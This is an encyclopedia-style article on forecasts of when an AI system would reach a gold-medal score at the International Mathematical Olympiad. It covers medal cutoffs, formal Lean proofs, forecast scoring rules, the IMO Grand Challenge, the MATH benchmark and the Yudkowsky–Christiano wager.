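# Forecasts of AI gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad

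## The olympiad, its medals and the ways of forecasting them

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest in which secondary-school students from more than a hundred countries write proofs for six problems. It began in Romania in 1959. From 2021 on, it also became a benchmark for artificial intelligence, as researchers, forecasters and prediction-market traders estimated when an AI system would score high enough for a gold medal and how likely that was. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that score in July 2025. Comparing the forecasts requires some knowledge of both the contest and forecasting, because the score needed for gold changes every year and a person's predicted date is not directly comparable to a market price.

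### The contest

Each country may send up to six contestants, all under 20 and not yet at university. The 2026 olympiad in Shanghai drew 666 contestants from 117 teams, according to *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026) by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which organises the US team. The IMO's *General Regulations* prescribe two papers on consecutive days, with three problems and four and a half hours for each. Contestants work alone with pens, rulers and compasses, and may not bring books, calculators or computers into the room. An AI system therefore cannot literally win a medal, but it can earn a gold-level score, meaning at least as many points as a human needed for gold that year.

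Contestants can score from 0 to 7 whole points on each of the six problems, for a maximum of 42. The leaders of the contestant's team mark each solution, and so, separately, do coordinators, who are markers provided by the host country. Both follow a marking scheme approved by the Jury, which consists of all the team leaders. Two coordinators then meet the team leader to agree on a mark. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to a captain for that problem, then to the chief coordinator, and finally to the Jury.

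Some problems ask for a number or a formula, but points are awarded mainly for the proof. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, noted before the 2025 contest that a correct answer without a proof earns at most 1 of the 7 points. A system trained only to produce correct answers could therefore get every answer right and still score very few points.

### Where the gold line falls

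The regulations limit medals to half the contestants, unless two thirds of the Jury agree to exceed that limit, and the ratio of gold to silver to bronze should be about 1:2:3. Gold therefore goes to about a sixth of medalists, or roughly the top 8% of contestants, and the regulations set no fixed score for it.

The Jury sets the medal boundaries after the marking. Myers (2026) explains in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* that since 2015 its members have voted using charts that show how many medals each option would produce, but not the scores behind the options, which makes it harder for leaders to vote in their own students' interest. Contestants with the same total get the same medal, so the number of medals can change only in jumps. In 2024, the Jury had to choose between 46 and 58 golds.

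The table combines the cutoffs in the IMO's *Results* with the 2026 figure from the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) and the 2026 medal count from Myers.

| Year | Gold cutoff | Gold medals | Share of contestants | Cutoff in full solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 25 | 48 | 7.8% | 3, plus 4 points |
| 2018 | 31 | 48 | 8.1% | 4, plus 3 points |
| 2019 | 31 | 52 | 8.4% | 4, plus 3 points |
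| 2020 | 31 | 49 | 8.0% | 4, plus 3 points |
| 2021 | 24 | 52 | 8.4% | 3, plus 3 points |
| 2022 | 34 | 44 | 7.5% | 4, plus 6 points |
| 2023 | 32 | 54 | 8.7% | 4, plus 4 points |
| 2024 | 29 | 58 | 9.5% | 4, plus 1 point |
| 2025 | 35 | 72 | 11.4% | 5 |
| 2026 | 29 | 55 | 8.3% | 4, plus 1 point |

Four full solutions make 28 points. That was comfortably enough for gold in 2017 and 2021, but one point short of gold in 2024 and 2026, and below the silver cutoff in 2022. The cutoffs differ because contestants' scores do. On average, contestants earned 28% of the available points in 2021 and 48% in 2022. The share of golds was large in 2025 because many students scored exactly 35.

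Epoch AI wrote that solving four problems was enough for gold in three of the ten years to 2024, and that five were needed in the other seven. That is right for a solver that earns either full marks or nothing on each problem. But humans often earn a point on a problem they don't solve, and in 2026 one British contestant won gold with four full solutions and one point on problem 6.

Forecasting gold for an AI system also meant forecasting how several hundred teenagers would do on problems nobody had chosen yet. Epoch AI called medals "a fickle metric" for this reason. AI systems and people find different problems hard, but only the people's scores affect the gold cutoff. An exam that is easy for AI systems but hard for students makes gold easier for an AI system to win, and the reverse can also happen.

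### Problem areas and difficulty

Olympiad problems come from four areas: algebra (equations, inequalities, sequences and unknown functions), combinatorics (counting, arrangements and games), classical geometry (triangles and circles), and number theory (whole numbers and divisibility). Each day's three problems normally go from easy to medium to hard, so problems 3 and 6 are usually the hardest.

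For finer distinctions, people use the ratings that Evan Chen, who teaches olympiad students, publishes in *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (Chen, 2025). The ratings go up in steps of 5. A problem rated 5 is the easiest that could respectably appear at the IMO, and one rated 25 is a typical medium problem. At 40, problems become too hard to be the second problem of the day. Only a handful of contestants solve a problem rated 45. A problem rated 50, which Chen labels "brutal", is the hardest that suits a timed exam, and fewer than about five contestants solve it. Higher ratings are for problems unfit for any exam.

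His ratings for 2000 to 2024 match the usual placing. No problem 1 or 4 is rated above 20, no problem 3 or 6 is rated below 25, and only two problems reach 50 (problem 6 in 2007 and in 2020). Problem 2 is the unpredictable one, with a rating of 45 in both 2011 and 2021. Of the 50 problems set as number 3 or 6, 18 were combinatorics. That mattered to forecasters because Epoch AI thought combinatorics problems tend to need less background knowledge and more creativity than the others, and it found creativity missing in the AI systems of early 2025.

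Chen warns that the ratings are one person's opinion, and he does not base them on results alone. In 2017, contestants averaged 0.04 points out of 7 on problem 3 and 2.3 on problem 2, yet he rates both at 40 because he thinks problem 2 used up contestants' time and a generous marking scheme inflated its scores. In *MOHS was a mistake* (vEnhance, 2024), a blog post under his online name, he went further and advised advanced students to ignore the scale. He also wrote that these students, who know olympiad problems very well, are bad at guessing how many people will solve a given problem, which determines the gold cutoff. Their guesses are often far from the statistics published a week later.

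### Proofs for people and proofs for programs

Contestants write natural-language proofs, that is, ordinary mathematical prose that a person has to read and judge. A formal proof uses a computer language such as Lean, and a program checks every step. The first problem of the first olympiad shows the difference. In English it reads:

*Prove that (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is irreducible for every natural number n.*

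Irreducible means that no whole number above 1 divides both the top and the bottom of the fraction. The Lean version of the claim is:

```
theorem imo_1959_p1 (n : ℕ) :
    Nat.gcd (21 * n + 4) (14 * n + 3) = 1 := by
  sorry
```

`n : ℕ` declares n to be a natural number, `Nat.gcd` is the greatest common divisor, and `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. *IMO 1959* (Scholes, 1998) gives human readers a one-line proof: 3(14n + 3) − 2(21n + 4) = 1. Any number that divides both the numerator and the denominator must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 1. Scholes leaves that last inference to the reader, but a Lean proof must include it.

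The extra labour grows quickly. In *A Lean Dataset for International Math Olympiad* (Yousefzadeh, Cao and Ospanov, 2024), the Lean proof of this problem takes 9 lines and that of problem 6 from 1985 takes 1,310. But Lean checks a finished proof almost instantly, and it catches errors that people miss. Other researchers had reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 could write a correct ordinary proof of a 2022 olympiad problem, but when Yousefzadeh and colleagues formalised the problem, they saw that the proof lacked a crucial step.

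Lean, though, only checks a proof against the formal statement as typed, which may contain errors. Yousefzadeh and colleagues describe a published "solution" to a 2009 problem in which the formal statement contained a mistake, and the proof used the mistake to derive a contradiction. Problems that ask for an answer add another difficulty. Myers, in *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, gives the example of finding every exponent n for which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. The answer is 1 and 2, but a solver could answer "the set of all such n". Lean would accept this because the set equals itself, so a human reviewer would have to reject it.

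Systems that write proofs in prose have orders of magnitude more text to learn from than systems that write formal proofs, as Google DeepMind (2024) noted. However, they can produce steps that look plausible but are wrong. The IMO Grand Challenge, an early public goal for AI at the olympiad, accepted only proofs written in Lean, a formal language.

### What a forecast can look like

The simplest forecast gives a probability for a single deadline, such as a 20% chance that some AI system reaches a gold-level score by the end of a given year.

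On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, users answer "when" questions by assigning probabilities to a range of dates. The site publishes a community prediction, which combines all users' forecasts and gives more weight to recent ones. It usually appears as a median date with quartiles. If the median is 2030 and the quartiles are 2026 and 2041, the community prediction gives the event a 25% chance of happening by 2026, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2041. Quoting only the median leaves out most of this information, including the substantial chance that the event happens by 2026.

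Prediction markets trade contracts that pay 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. A price of 0.30 implies a probability of roughly 30%, because a trader who thinks the probability is 50% expects to gain 0.20 on each contract and will keep buying until the price rises. Prices on distant events can stay somewhat off, because few traders want to lock up money for years to correct a small error. A private bet also implies a probability. Someone who stakes 1 to win 9 breaks even on average if the chance of winning is 10%.

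All of these depend on resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the answer to a question is yes or no. "An AI wins gold at the IMO" is too vague to settle on its own. The rules must specify whether the system gets the contestants' nine hours or unlimited time, whether it may write prose or must use Lean, who marks the solutions, and by what date the result must be public. Two people with identical views about AI can give very different forecasts if one is answering a stricter question.

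### Scoring forecasts afterwards

Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule turns each probability into a grade. The log score is

$$\text{log score} = \log_2 p$$

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The best possible score is 0 and all others are negative. Say Ann gave an event 25% and Bob gave it 6.25%, and it happened. Ann scores log₂(1/4) = −2 and Bob scores log₂(1/16) = −4, so Ann leads by 2 bits, one for each doubling of the probability. Had the event not happened, Bob would have led, but only by 0.32 bits (−0.09 against −0.42).

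The Brier score is a squared error:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - y)^2$$

*p* is the probability the forecaster gave the event, and *y* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, Ann scores (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56 and Bob scores 0.88. If it does not, Ann scores 0.06 and Bob scores 0.004.

Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Some scoring rules lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a naive rule that awards forecasters the probability they gave to the actual outcome. On the question of whether a fair die will show a six, a forecaster who says 5% averages 0.80 points and an honest one who says 17% averages 0.72, so the rule rewards exaggeration. The Brier score does not. If the true chance is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)²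 + (1 − *q*)*p*². Its slope in *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the penalty is smallest when *p* = *q*.

The two rules treat confident mistakes differently. No single Brier penalty exceeds 1, while the log score has no lower limit, so a forecaster who gave 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity. Under the log score, moving from 99% to 99.9% gains about 0.01 bits if the forecaster is right and loses 3.3 bits if not. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) adds that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so choosing a rule partly means choosing which errors matter.

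A single event provides very little evidence about who forecasts better. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) compares six invented forecasts of one football match, and the winner is the person who gave the victorious team 100%, which may simply have been reckless. Ann's 2-bit lead over Bob is likewise only weak evidence that her forecast was better. A judge who at first found her 25% and Bob's 6.25% equally believable should, after the event, favour hers by four to one, which leaves a 20% chance that Bob's was the better forecast.

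## 2019 to 2021: the IMO Grand Challenge and the MATH forecasting contest

In September 2019, Leonardo de Moura, the Microsoft researcher who created Lean, announced the IMO Grand Challenge on the chat forum of Lean's users. The challenge was to build an AI system that could win a gold medal. Daniel Selsam, also of Microsoft Research, was one of its founders. In *IMO Grand Challenge* (de Moura, 2019), a forum member asked about a reward, and de Moura listed glory and seven-digit salaries. Selsam explained in *Team* (Massot, 2019) that the challenge's committee was just a list of people who thought the goal was productive and would help write the rules.

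One of them was Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who won an IMO gold medal in 1987. He had laughed when the idea came up at a conference that April, because computers seemed "a million miles from this". By September he was a little less sure. He and others had written some olympiad solutions in Lean and found a few straightforward. Many proofs of olympiad inequalities are also short. He still considered gold a very lofty ambition, but he could imagine a program solving the occasional problem.

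### Lean in, Lean out

Under the rules proposed on the IMO Grand Challenge website, people would translate each problem into Lean, and the system would have to return a Lean proof. The founders chose this "formal-to-formal" design to remove ambiguity about scoring, since a program would decide whether a proof was correct. Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, would have to finish within ten minutes, roughly the time a human marker spends on a contestant's solution.

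A system could not earn partial credit, so it could score only multiples of 7. The gold cutoff was 31 in 2018, 2019 and 2020, so a system would have needed five complete solutions in each of those years, while a human could win gold with four complete solutions and three points of partial credit on the other two problems.

The system had four and a half hours for each set of three problems, the same as human contestants, but could use any amount of computing power. A search that would take a month on one machine was therefore allowed if hundreds of machines running in parallel could finish it within the time limit.

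The system also had to be open-source, easy to reproduce and public before the first day of the contest, and it could not query the internet. Selsam later explained in *The Aim and Timeline IMO Grand Challenge* (Rute, 2021), another forum discussion, that he required openness because he wanted the winning technology to advance science as much as possible. The early release also guarded against a system doing well because its training data contained the answers. Selsam considered success on old olympiad problems nearly worthless as evidence and asked researchers not to "over-claim" before they had done well on a new IMO.

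The website called these rules a preliminary proposal, and by May 2021 Selsam was willing to relax them. He doubted that the open-source rule was feasible if the winner was an organisation's only billion-dollar model. He also expected the committee to accept a system that read and wrote ordinary prose without using Lean. After that, anyone forecasting "the IMO Grand Challenge" could have meant either the strict or the relaxed version. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano soon used the rules in a bet as well.

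### What machines could prove

In Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold* (2020), de Moura said that if Lean had entered the September 2020 olympiad, "we'd probably get a zero". Lean checked proofs and automated some of the tedious parts, but it did not find proofs of olympiad problems. Its library covered most of the first two years of a mathematics degree but had elementary gaps that mattered for the IMO. In May 2021, Selsam wrote that the project was still a long way from being able even to state geometry problems in Lean.

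The plan was to have mathematicians write detailed formal proofs of old problems, extract the strategies behind them, and train a system to search among those strategies, much as Go programs search among moves. Selsam recognized that the analogy was limited because, unlike a Go player, who knows the rules, a mathematician has to find the best game before finding the best move in it. Buzzard's example was Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, which begins by multiplying all the known primes together and adding 1. The rest of the proof is simple, but coming up with that first step was the hard part for a program.

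Neural networks had begun to write formal proofs by then, though of statements much easier than IMO problems. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reproduces part of a proof by GPT-f, an OpenAI model that worked in the formal language Metamath. The theorem is that if (n + 1)/2 is a natural number, then n is odd. Neural networks were better at calculation, and one solved more than 95% of a set of computer-generated integration problems.

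Even GPT-f's successes in Lean relied on human work. Selsam pointed out that when it used `simp`, a command that simplifies an expression, it drew on ten thousand facts that Lean's users had labelled for the purpose. Scott Morrison, a mathematician on the forum, said he would be extremely impressed if any system could convincingly score 1 point out of 42. OpenAI later trained a Lean prover with the Grand Challenge in mind and described it as "very far from best-student performance" because it solved challenging olympiad problems only occasionally.

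### What became of the challenge

Selsam wanted the Grand Challenge to shape AI research in the 2020s as ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, had in the 2010s. The contest never took place. "Not this year," he wrote in July 2021 in *IMO 2021* (Myers, 2021), because the team was busy with a new version of Lean and with moving the library to it. In August 2023, Buzzard confirmed in the discussion *Current status?* (Lacker, 2020) that the committee had done nothing in years. The committee never settled how to pose problems that ask for an answer, where a solver can satisfy Lean by restating the question. Joseph Myers, who was not on the committee, published his own conventions in *Suggested formalization conventions* (Myers, 2025).

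In November 2023, the trading firm XTX Markets adopted part of the IMO Grand Challenge's idea when it launched the $10 million AIMO Prize. According to Opdyke's *Loh Appointed to Advisory Committee of $10M AIMO Prize*, the fund is meant to produce a publicly shared model capable of IMO gold. The prize kept the Grand Challenge's emphasis on openness but not its use of Lean. Systems must read problems in the form contestants see and write solutions that a panel of experts can grade.

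After AI systems reached gold-level scores in July 2025, Lean users agreed in *gdm claims gold medal* (Thaman, 2025) that the winning systems had not met the Grand Challenge, because they were proprietary and wrote their proofs in prose. One participant suggested relaxing the conditions, but Buzzard answered that the intent had "absolutely" been to demand theorem provers and open-source methods. The startup Harmonic published Lean proofs that month, but Myers asked in *Harmonic* (Meiburg, 2025) whether its system had received the answers with the questions. Liu (2026), in *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025*, also classes Harmonic's system as proprietary.

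By January 2023, Selsam had changed his mind about the formal route. According to Jason Rute, a researcher who works on AI for theorem proving, Selsam once thought a win with proofs written in prose so unlikely that he promised to resign if it happened. That month he called formal systems the underdog. He argued that they needed a lot of human labour that few people had an incentive to do, whereas language models kept improving as companies made them bigger, and he expected those models to succeed at the IMO as a side effect. He conceded that current models were "nowhere near" it. Mario Carneiro, another forum member, objected that models were becoming so expensive that their owners would not bother to run them on olympiad problems. This was a reasonable worry, since the prize had no commercial value, but it turned out to be wrong.

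### The MATH dataset

In 2021, the best evidence on bigger models and mathematics pointed against Selsam's later view. It came from the MATH dataset, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in March of that year. MATH contains 12,500 problems from American school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. Each has a worked solution and a short final answer, and a program marks a model's attempt by comparing its final answer with the correct one. A typical easy problem, in paraphrase:

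*Tom owns six marbles: one red, one green, one blue and three yellow ones that look alike. How many different-looking pairs can he pick?*

There is one pair of yellow marbles and there are six pairs with two different colours, so the answer is 7.

Language models solved only 3.0% to 6.9% of the problems, and at most 15% of the easiest ones. The highest-scoring model was a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which had been trained on a large collection of extra exercises. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters but without that extra training, scored 5.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave 20 of the problems to university students, who had an hour and had to calculate by hand. A student who disliked mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time IMO gold medallist scored 90%.

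Hendrycks and colleagues then estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% accuracy. Extrapolating from the GPT-2 models' scores gives a similar figure. Accuracy rose from 5.4% at 0.1 billion parameters to 6.9% at 1.5 billion, or about 1.3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, gaining another 33 points would take 26 more tenfold increases. They concluded that relying on scale alone was impractical and that progress would need new algorithms.

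The calculation was sound given its assumptions, but it extrapolated from a gain of 1.5 points over a further 26 orders of magnitude in model size and held everything else fixed. It was little help in predicting how soon someone would find a better way to train the models.

### The contest on Hypermind

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher and one of the creators of MATH, asked forecasters to predict the best results that AI systems would achieve on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. His group commissioned the contest on Hypermind, a forecasting platform. One of the benchmarks was MATH, and the others covered specialised knowledge, video recognition and resistance to deliberately misleading images. Two further questions were about the computing power used by different countries and organisations.

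Forecasters submitted probability distributions and competed for $30,000, including $3,000 for the 2022 questions and $12,000 for the 2025 questions. Each benchmark had a pool of $5,000 over the four years. With 60 to 70 participants, the average was about $80 per person for each benchmark, or $20 for each year's forecast, which is not much for careful research. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, complained that the fixed pool discouraged people from sharing their reasoning and that the interface did not let them enter distributions as wide as they wanted. The central estimates are therefore more informative than the ranges around them.

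| | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Best result in August 2021 | 6.9% |
| Crowd forecast for June 2022 | 12.7% |
| Crowd forecast for June 2023 | 21% |
| Crowd forecast for June 2024 | 31% |
| Crowd forecast for June 2025 | 52% |

Steinhardt found these numbers astonishingly high. He wasn't sure that his own range for 2025 would have included 50%, and he called the implied path to 80% by about 2028 "wild". He still assumed that the forecasters were right and he was wrong, and he raised his expectations for AI. Lifland thought this was too deferential to a contest that anyone could enter, and he forecast slower progress than the crowd. Other researchers may have been more sceptical still. At least one told Steinhardt's group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

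Steinhardt also asked his doctoral student Alexander Wei for a forecast. In a July 2025 post quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), Wei recalled predicting a score of 30% on MATH by July 2025 and thinking everyone else was too optimistic. When he wrote the post, he was leading OpenAI's olympiad work, and his model had just reached a gold-level score. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* describes the work as the project of a three-person team.

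Everyone, including the crowd, had been too pessimistic about progress on the MATH dataset. The best accuracy was 50.3% by June 2022 and 94.8% by the end of 2024. The second figure settled the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021). Prieto (2023) found in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* that forecasters in a separate contest had also underestimated benchmark progress.

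### From short answers to proofs

None of these forecasts was about the IMO, and accuracy on MATH was a weak guide to it, most obviously because MATH marks only the final answer while the IMO marks the whole argument. A model that added Tom's four colours to his three yellow marbles would also get the answer 7 and receive full credit on MATH, but an IMO marker would give it one point at most. Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2021 that models were less accurate when they wrote out a solution before giving an answer.

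Longer solutions also leave more room for error. Wei estimated that a top human needs about one minute for a MATH problem and about 100 minutes for an IMO problem. If a proof were a chain of 100 one-minute steps and a solver got each step right 95% of the time, the whole proof would be correct with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Real solvers should do better if they notice and fix their mistakes.

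Short answers are also easier to train on, because a program can mark millions of them and reward a model for each correct one. A prose proof may run to several pages and take an expert hours to grade. Wei counted this difficulty in grading among the main obstacles his team had to overcome.

MATH was also too easy to tell the best human solvers apart. The three-time gold medallist and a student who had qualified several times for the USAMO, the American national olympiad, each got 18 of the 20 sample problems right. The medallist lost marks only to arithmetic slips. A high score on MATH therefore could not show whether a model was at the level of a USAMO qualifier or an IMO gold medallist. When a marker at the 2023 IMO tried ChatGPT on problem 1, a year after a different model had passed 50% on MATH, it produced nonsense and did not even guess the right answer.

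Forecasters relied on MATH results anyway. Rute had been 99% sure that the first system to meet the Grand Challenge would write formal proofs, but he lowered this to 80% because of Minerva, the Google language model that scored 50.3% on MATH. A trader on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* cited the unexpectedly fast progress on MATH as evidence. In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Lifland gave MATH as one reason for bringing his median date for far more powerful AI forward to about 2050.

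Rute's revision holds up best, because it depended on what kind of system was improving, not on how close any system was to gold. Minerva wrote its solutions in prose and improved far faster than people had expected of such models. Together, these facts made a prose system a more plausible winner, though neither implied that Minerva could write an olympiad proof.

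## November 2021 to February 2022: the Yudkowsky–Christiano wager

Three months after the first Hypermind forecasts, two well-known writers on AI risk estimated the chance of an AI gold at the olympiad itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be capable of gold by the end of 2025. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had competed at the 2008 IMO, settled on 8%. Both men thought gold unlikely. They staked some of their reputation as forecasters on the difference, but no money.

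### The argument behind the wager

Their underlying disagreement was about how suddenly AI would change the world. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already transforms the economy. He therefore expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky answered the essay on Discord in September 2021, and MIRI (2021) published the transcript on 22 November.

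Yudkowsky's main objection was that an AI with 95% of the necessary technology need not have even 10% of the impact. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery of humans but have built no nuclear plants. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added little to existing techniques but still broke the trend in computer Go. He expected the economy to grow at its usual rate until an AI abruptly killed everyone.

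Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) had trouble turning their disagreement into a bet, because both forecast the next few years largely by extending current trends. They considered betting on revenue from OpenAI's programming model Codex, and later on self-driving cars, machine translation and romantic chatbots. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or if it took a massive leap in two. Christiano replied that someone who wants later events to count in his favour has to say something about them in advance. Christiano was willing to bet on 10% growth in the world economy within one year, but Yudkowsky could win that bet only when the world was about to end.

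In the comments under the transcript, Yudkowsky suggested he might be more optimistic than Christiano about theorem proving. He suspected the field lacked one key idea, as computer Go had until programs combined neural networks with tree search. He would not be surprised by "shocking headlines" in 2023 and a win at the IMO Grand Challenge in 2024. Christiano put a 2024 win at about 1%. His median guess was that in five years, automated systems would solve 10% of the problems shortlisted for the IMO, excluding geometry and inequalities in three variables.

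Yudkowsky's figure of 16% was a rough lower bound. A commenter mentioned that Metaculus users gave the Grand Challenge about an 8% chance of being met by 2025. Yudkowsky said his own probability was at least 16%, and later described this as doubling the Metaculus forecast. He added that he would have to look into the subject before saying how much higher he would go.

Yudkowsky also asked how much warning Christiano expected to get. He argued that sceptics who say "not for years" are usually right, but only because most years are not the year in which the thing happens. He thought such confidence was rarely justified more than two years ahead. He had once asked a gathering of AI experts to name the least impressive feat that AI definitely could not achieve within two years. Only one named anything, a language-comprehension test called Winograd schemas, and AI systems passed it the year after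 the two years were up.

Christiano agreed that four years was a short time in this field. Theorem proving had received so little investment that someone could increase the computing power by several orders of magnitude, and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. He expected to become less confident as systems came closer to gold. But he thought that even a lot of easy progress would not get them there by 2025.

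### From 1% to 8%

Christiano raised his estimate to perhaps 2% for the next three years and then to just under 4% by the end of 2025. At that point he was relying on memories from 2008, and he recalled that gold usually required solving five of the six problems. He guessed that simple automation without deep learning could solve 5–10% of olympiad problems and that modest progress might raise this to 20–40%, or one or two problems per contest.

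Then he looked up the problems and cutoffs for 2011 to 2020 and imagined how "a very impressive automated theorem prover" would have done. Since he assumed no partial credit, the cutoff determined how many problems the prover could miss and still win gold.

| Contest | Problems it could miss | Christiano's verdict on gold | Where he expected trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2 | Seems possible | Little: problems 3 and 6 both look open to brute force |
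| 2012 | 2 | Tough but possible | Problems 3 and 6 |
| 2013 | 1 | Probably not possible | Problems 2 and 6 |
| 2014 | 1 | Probably not possible | Problem 6, and either 2 or 5 |
| 2015 | 2 | Seems possible | Problem 6, and perhaps 3 |
| 2016 | 1 | Probably not possible | Problems 3 and 6, and perhaps 2 and 5 |
| 2017 | 2 | Tough but possible | Problem 3, and perhaps 5 and 6 |
| 2018 | 1 | Tough but possible | Problem 3, and perhaps 5 |
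| 2019 | 1 | Tough but possible | Problem 3, and perhaps 5 |
| 2020 | 1 | Unlikely | Problems 3 and 6, and perhaps 4 or 5 |

The exercise went worse for his forecast than he had expected. In four of the ten years, solving four problems was enough for gold. He also realised developers could keep entering until they met an easy year. He thought a serious attempt by DeepMind or OpenAI would probably earn at least an honourable mention, which a contestant without a medal gets for one perfect solution, and that the publicity might then lead to a larger effort. "Overall I'm feeling bad about my 4%," he wrote.

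Christiano raised his probability of gold from 4% to 8%, partly because of the problems themselves. He said that other people's higher estimates had probably influenced him too. His final figure matched the Metaculus forecast, which Yudkowsky had doubled to get his own estimate, so the wager also compared Yudkowsky's forecast with the Metaculus crowd's.

### The "hardest problem" rule

Christiano kept the 4% but applied it to a different event, which he thought was closer to his intuition: that an AI built before the contest would solve the hardest problem at the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 IMO. He expected solving the hardest problems and winning gold to be less closely linked for machines than for humans, because a machine could win gold in a lucky year by solving everything else.

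He would have preferred to pick the hardest problem after seeing each exam, but he committed himself to a rule. Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, stated it as follows:

- The hardest problem is normally problem 6.
- It is problem 3 instead if problem 6 is geometry, or if problem 3 is combinatorics and problem 6 is algebra.

The exceptions reflect what he thought was hard for machines. Programs could already solve much of olympiad geometry by calculation, while combinatorics tends to need an idea specific to the problem. In 2019, for example, problem 6 was geometry, so the rule would have picked problem 3, which was combinatorics. The rule would have worked less well in 2017, when it would have kept problem 6 because it was number theory, even though hardly anyone scored on problem 3.

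A commenter pointed out another weakness, which was that the rule could pick an inequality that is hard for people but easy for programs. In 2005, problem 3 was an inequality in three variables, and the rule would have picked it if problem 6 had been geometry. Some inequalities can be proved by writing the difference between the two sides as a sum of squares. For example, a² + b² is at least 2ab because the difference is (a − b)², and a square is never negative. A program can search for a similar sum of squares in much harder cases, and the resulting Lean proof might be one line long.

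Christiano conceded the point and estimated its effect on his forecast. He put the chance of a three-variable inequality in the hardest position at 2–3% a year, or about 10% over four contests. If someone made a serious effort, a machine might solve it half the time. That gives 5%, more than his 4% for the whole event. The 4% could be right only if a serious effort was unlikely, and he had just argued that early success might attract one. He left the number unchanged but said he would want to reword the rule before betting on it.

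### How a machine could win without it

The most detailed criticism of the 8% came from a 2016 silver medallist who had recently served on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, a contest often considered harder than the IMO. He thought a program could probably solve most IMO geometry problems already. Once someone has translated the diagram into coordinates, the problem becomes a system of polynomial equations, which a computer can work through. The IMO Jury would not reject a problem for being solvable this way if the calculation would take a good contestant many hours, but a calculation of that length is feasible for a program.

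He then sketched an exam with two geometry problems. The machine would need to solve both, along with the easy combinatorics problem and one medium problem in algebra or number theory, for a total of 28 points. If the cutoff was higher, it would need both medium problems. AlphaCode, DeepMind's program for competitive programming, had made him more than 50% confident that machines would be able to solve easy combinatorics problems of this kind by 2024. His example of a lucky year was 2015, when the five easiest problems included two in geometry, an equation in whole numbers and an equation for an unknown function, all types that suit specialised programs. A machine that could not solve problem 6 could still have scored 35 that year, when the cutoff was 26.

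By this argument, gold should have been much more than twice as likely as solving the hardest problem. Christiano found the argument plausible and agreed that machines would get most geometry problems "for free", but he thought too many problems on a typical exam would still be out of reach.

This was less reassuring because the forecast covered four contests. In Christiano's review, two exams in ten looked possible for a strong prover. If each new exam had the same 20% chance of being possible, the chance of at least one among four would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. A strong prover ready by 2022 would therefore have had a fair chance of getting such an exam, but one ready only for the 2025 contest would have had a single try. The 8% forecast depended mostly on how soon someone would build such a prover, which he could not estimate from old exams.

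Other readers gave less argument for their views. One put the probability at 30% and, when asked why, offered only an intuition that the task would be easier than most people thought. Another would have taken Yudkowsky's side, and believed that most people working in deep learning would put the probability above 16%. This made Christiano uneasy, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to have the unusual opinion. A third reader opened a market on Manifold, a site where people trade mostly with play money, and one trader there sold the price down from 58% to 40%. The trader called this a "steal" but expected the money to be locked up for years.

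### Two wordings

Yudkowsky and Christiano never agreed on a single text for the wager. In November, Yudkowsky noticed that the Grand Challenge required developers to publish their system before the contest, and he declined to forecast whether anyone would. He restated his claim as a more than 16% probability of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Results on old IMO problems that the system had not trained on could demonstrate this capability. Christiano did not care about open source either, but he described an AI built before the IMO that could win gold in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, under the Grand Challenge's time limits.

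Christiano returned to the subject in February 2022, after OpenAI announced its Lean prover. One commenter in *OpenAI solves some formal math olympiad problems* did not consider the prover a huge breakthrough. Christiano's post quoted Yudkowsky's wording and then summarised both forecasts in Christiano's own words, and nobody seems to have objected.

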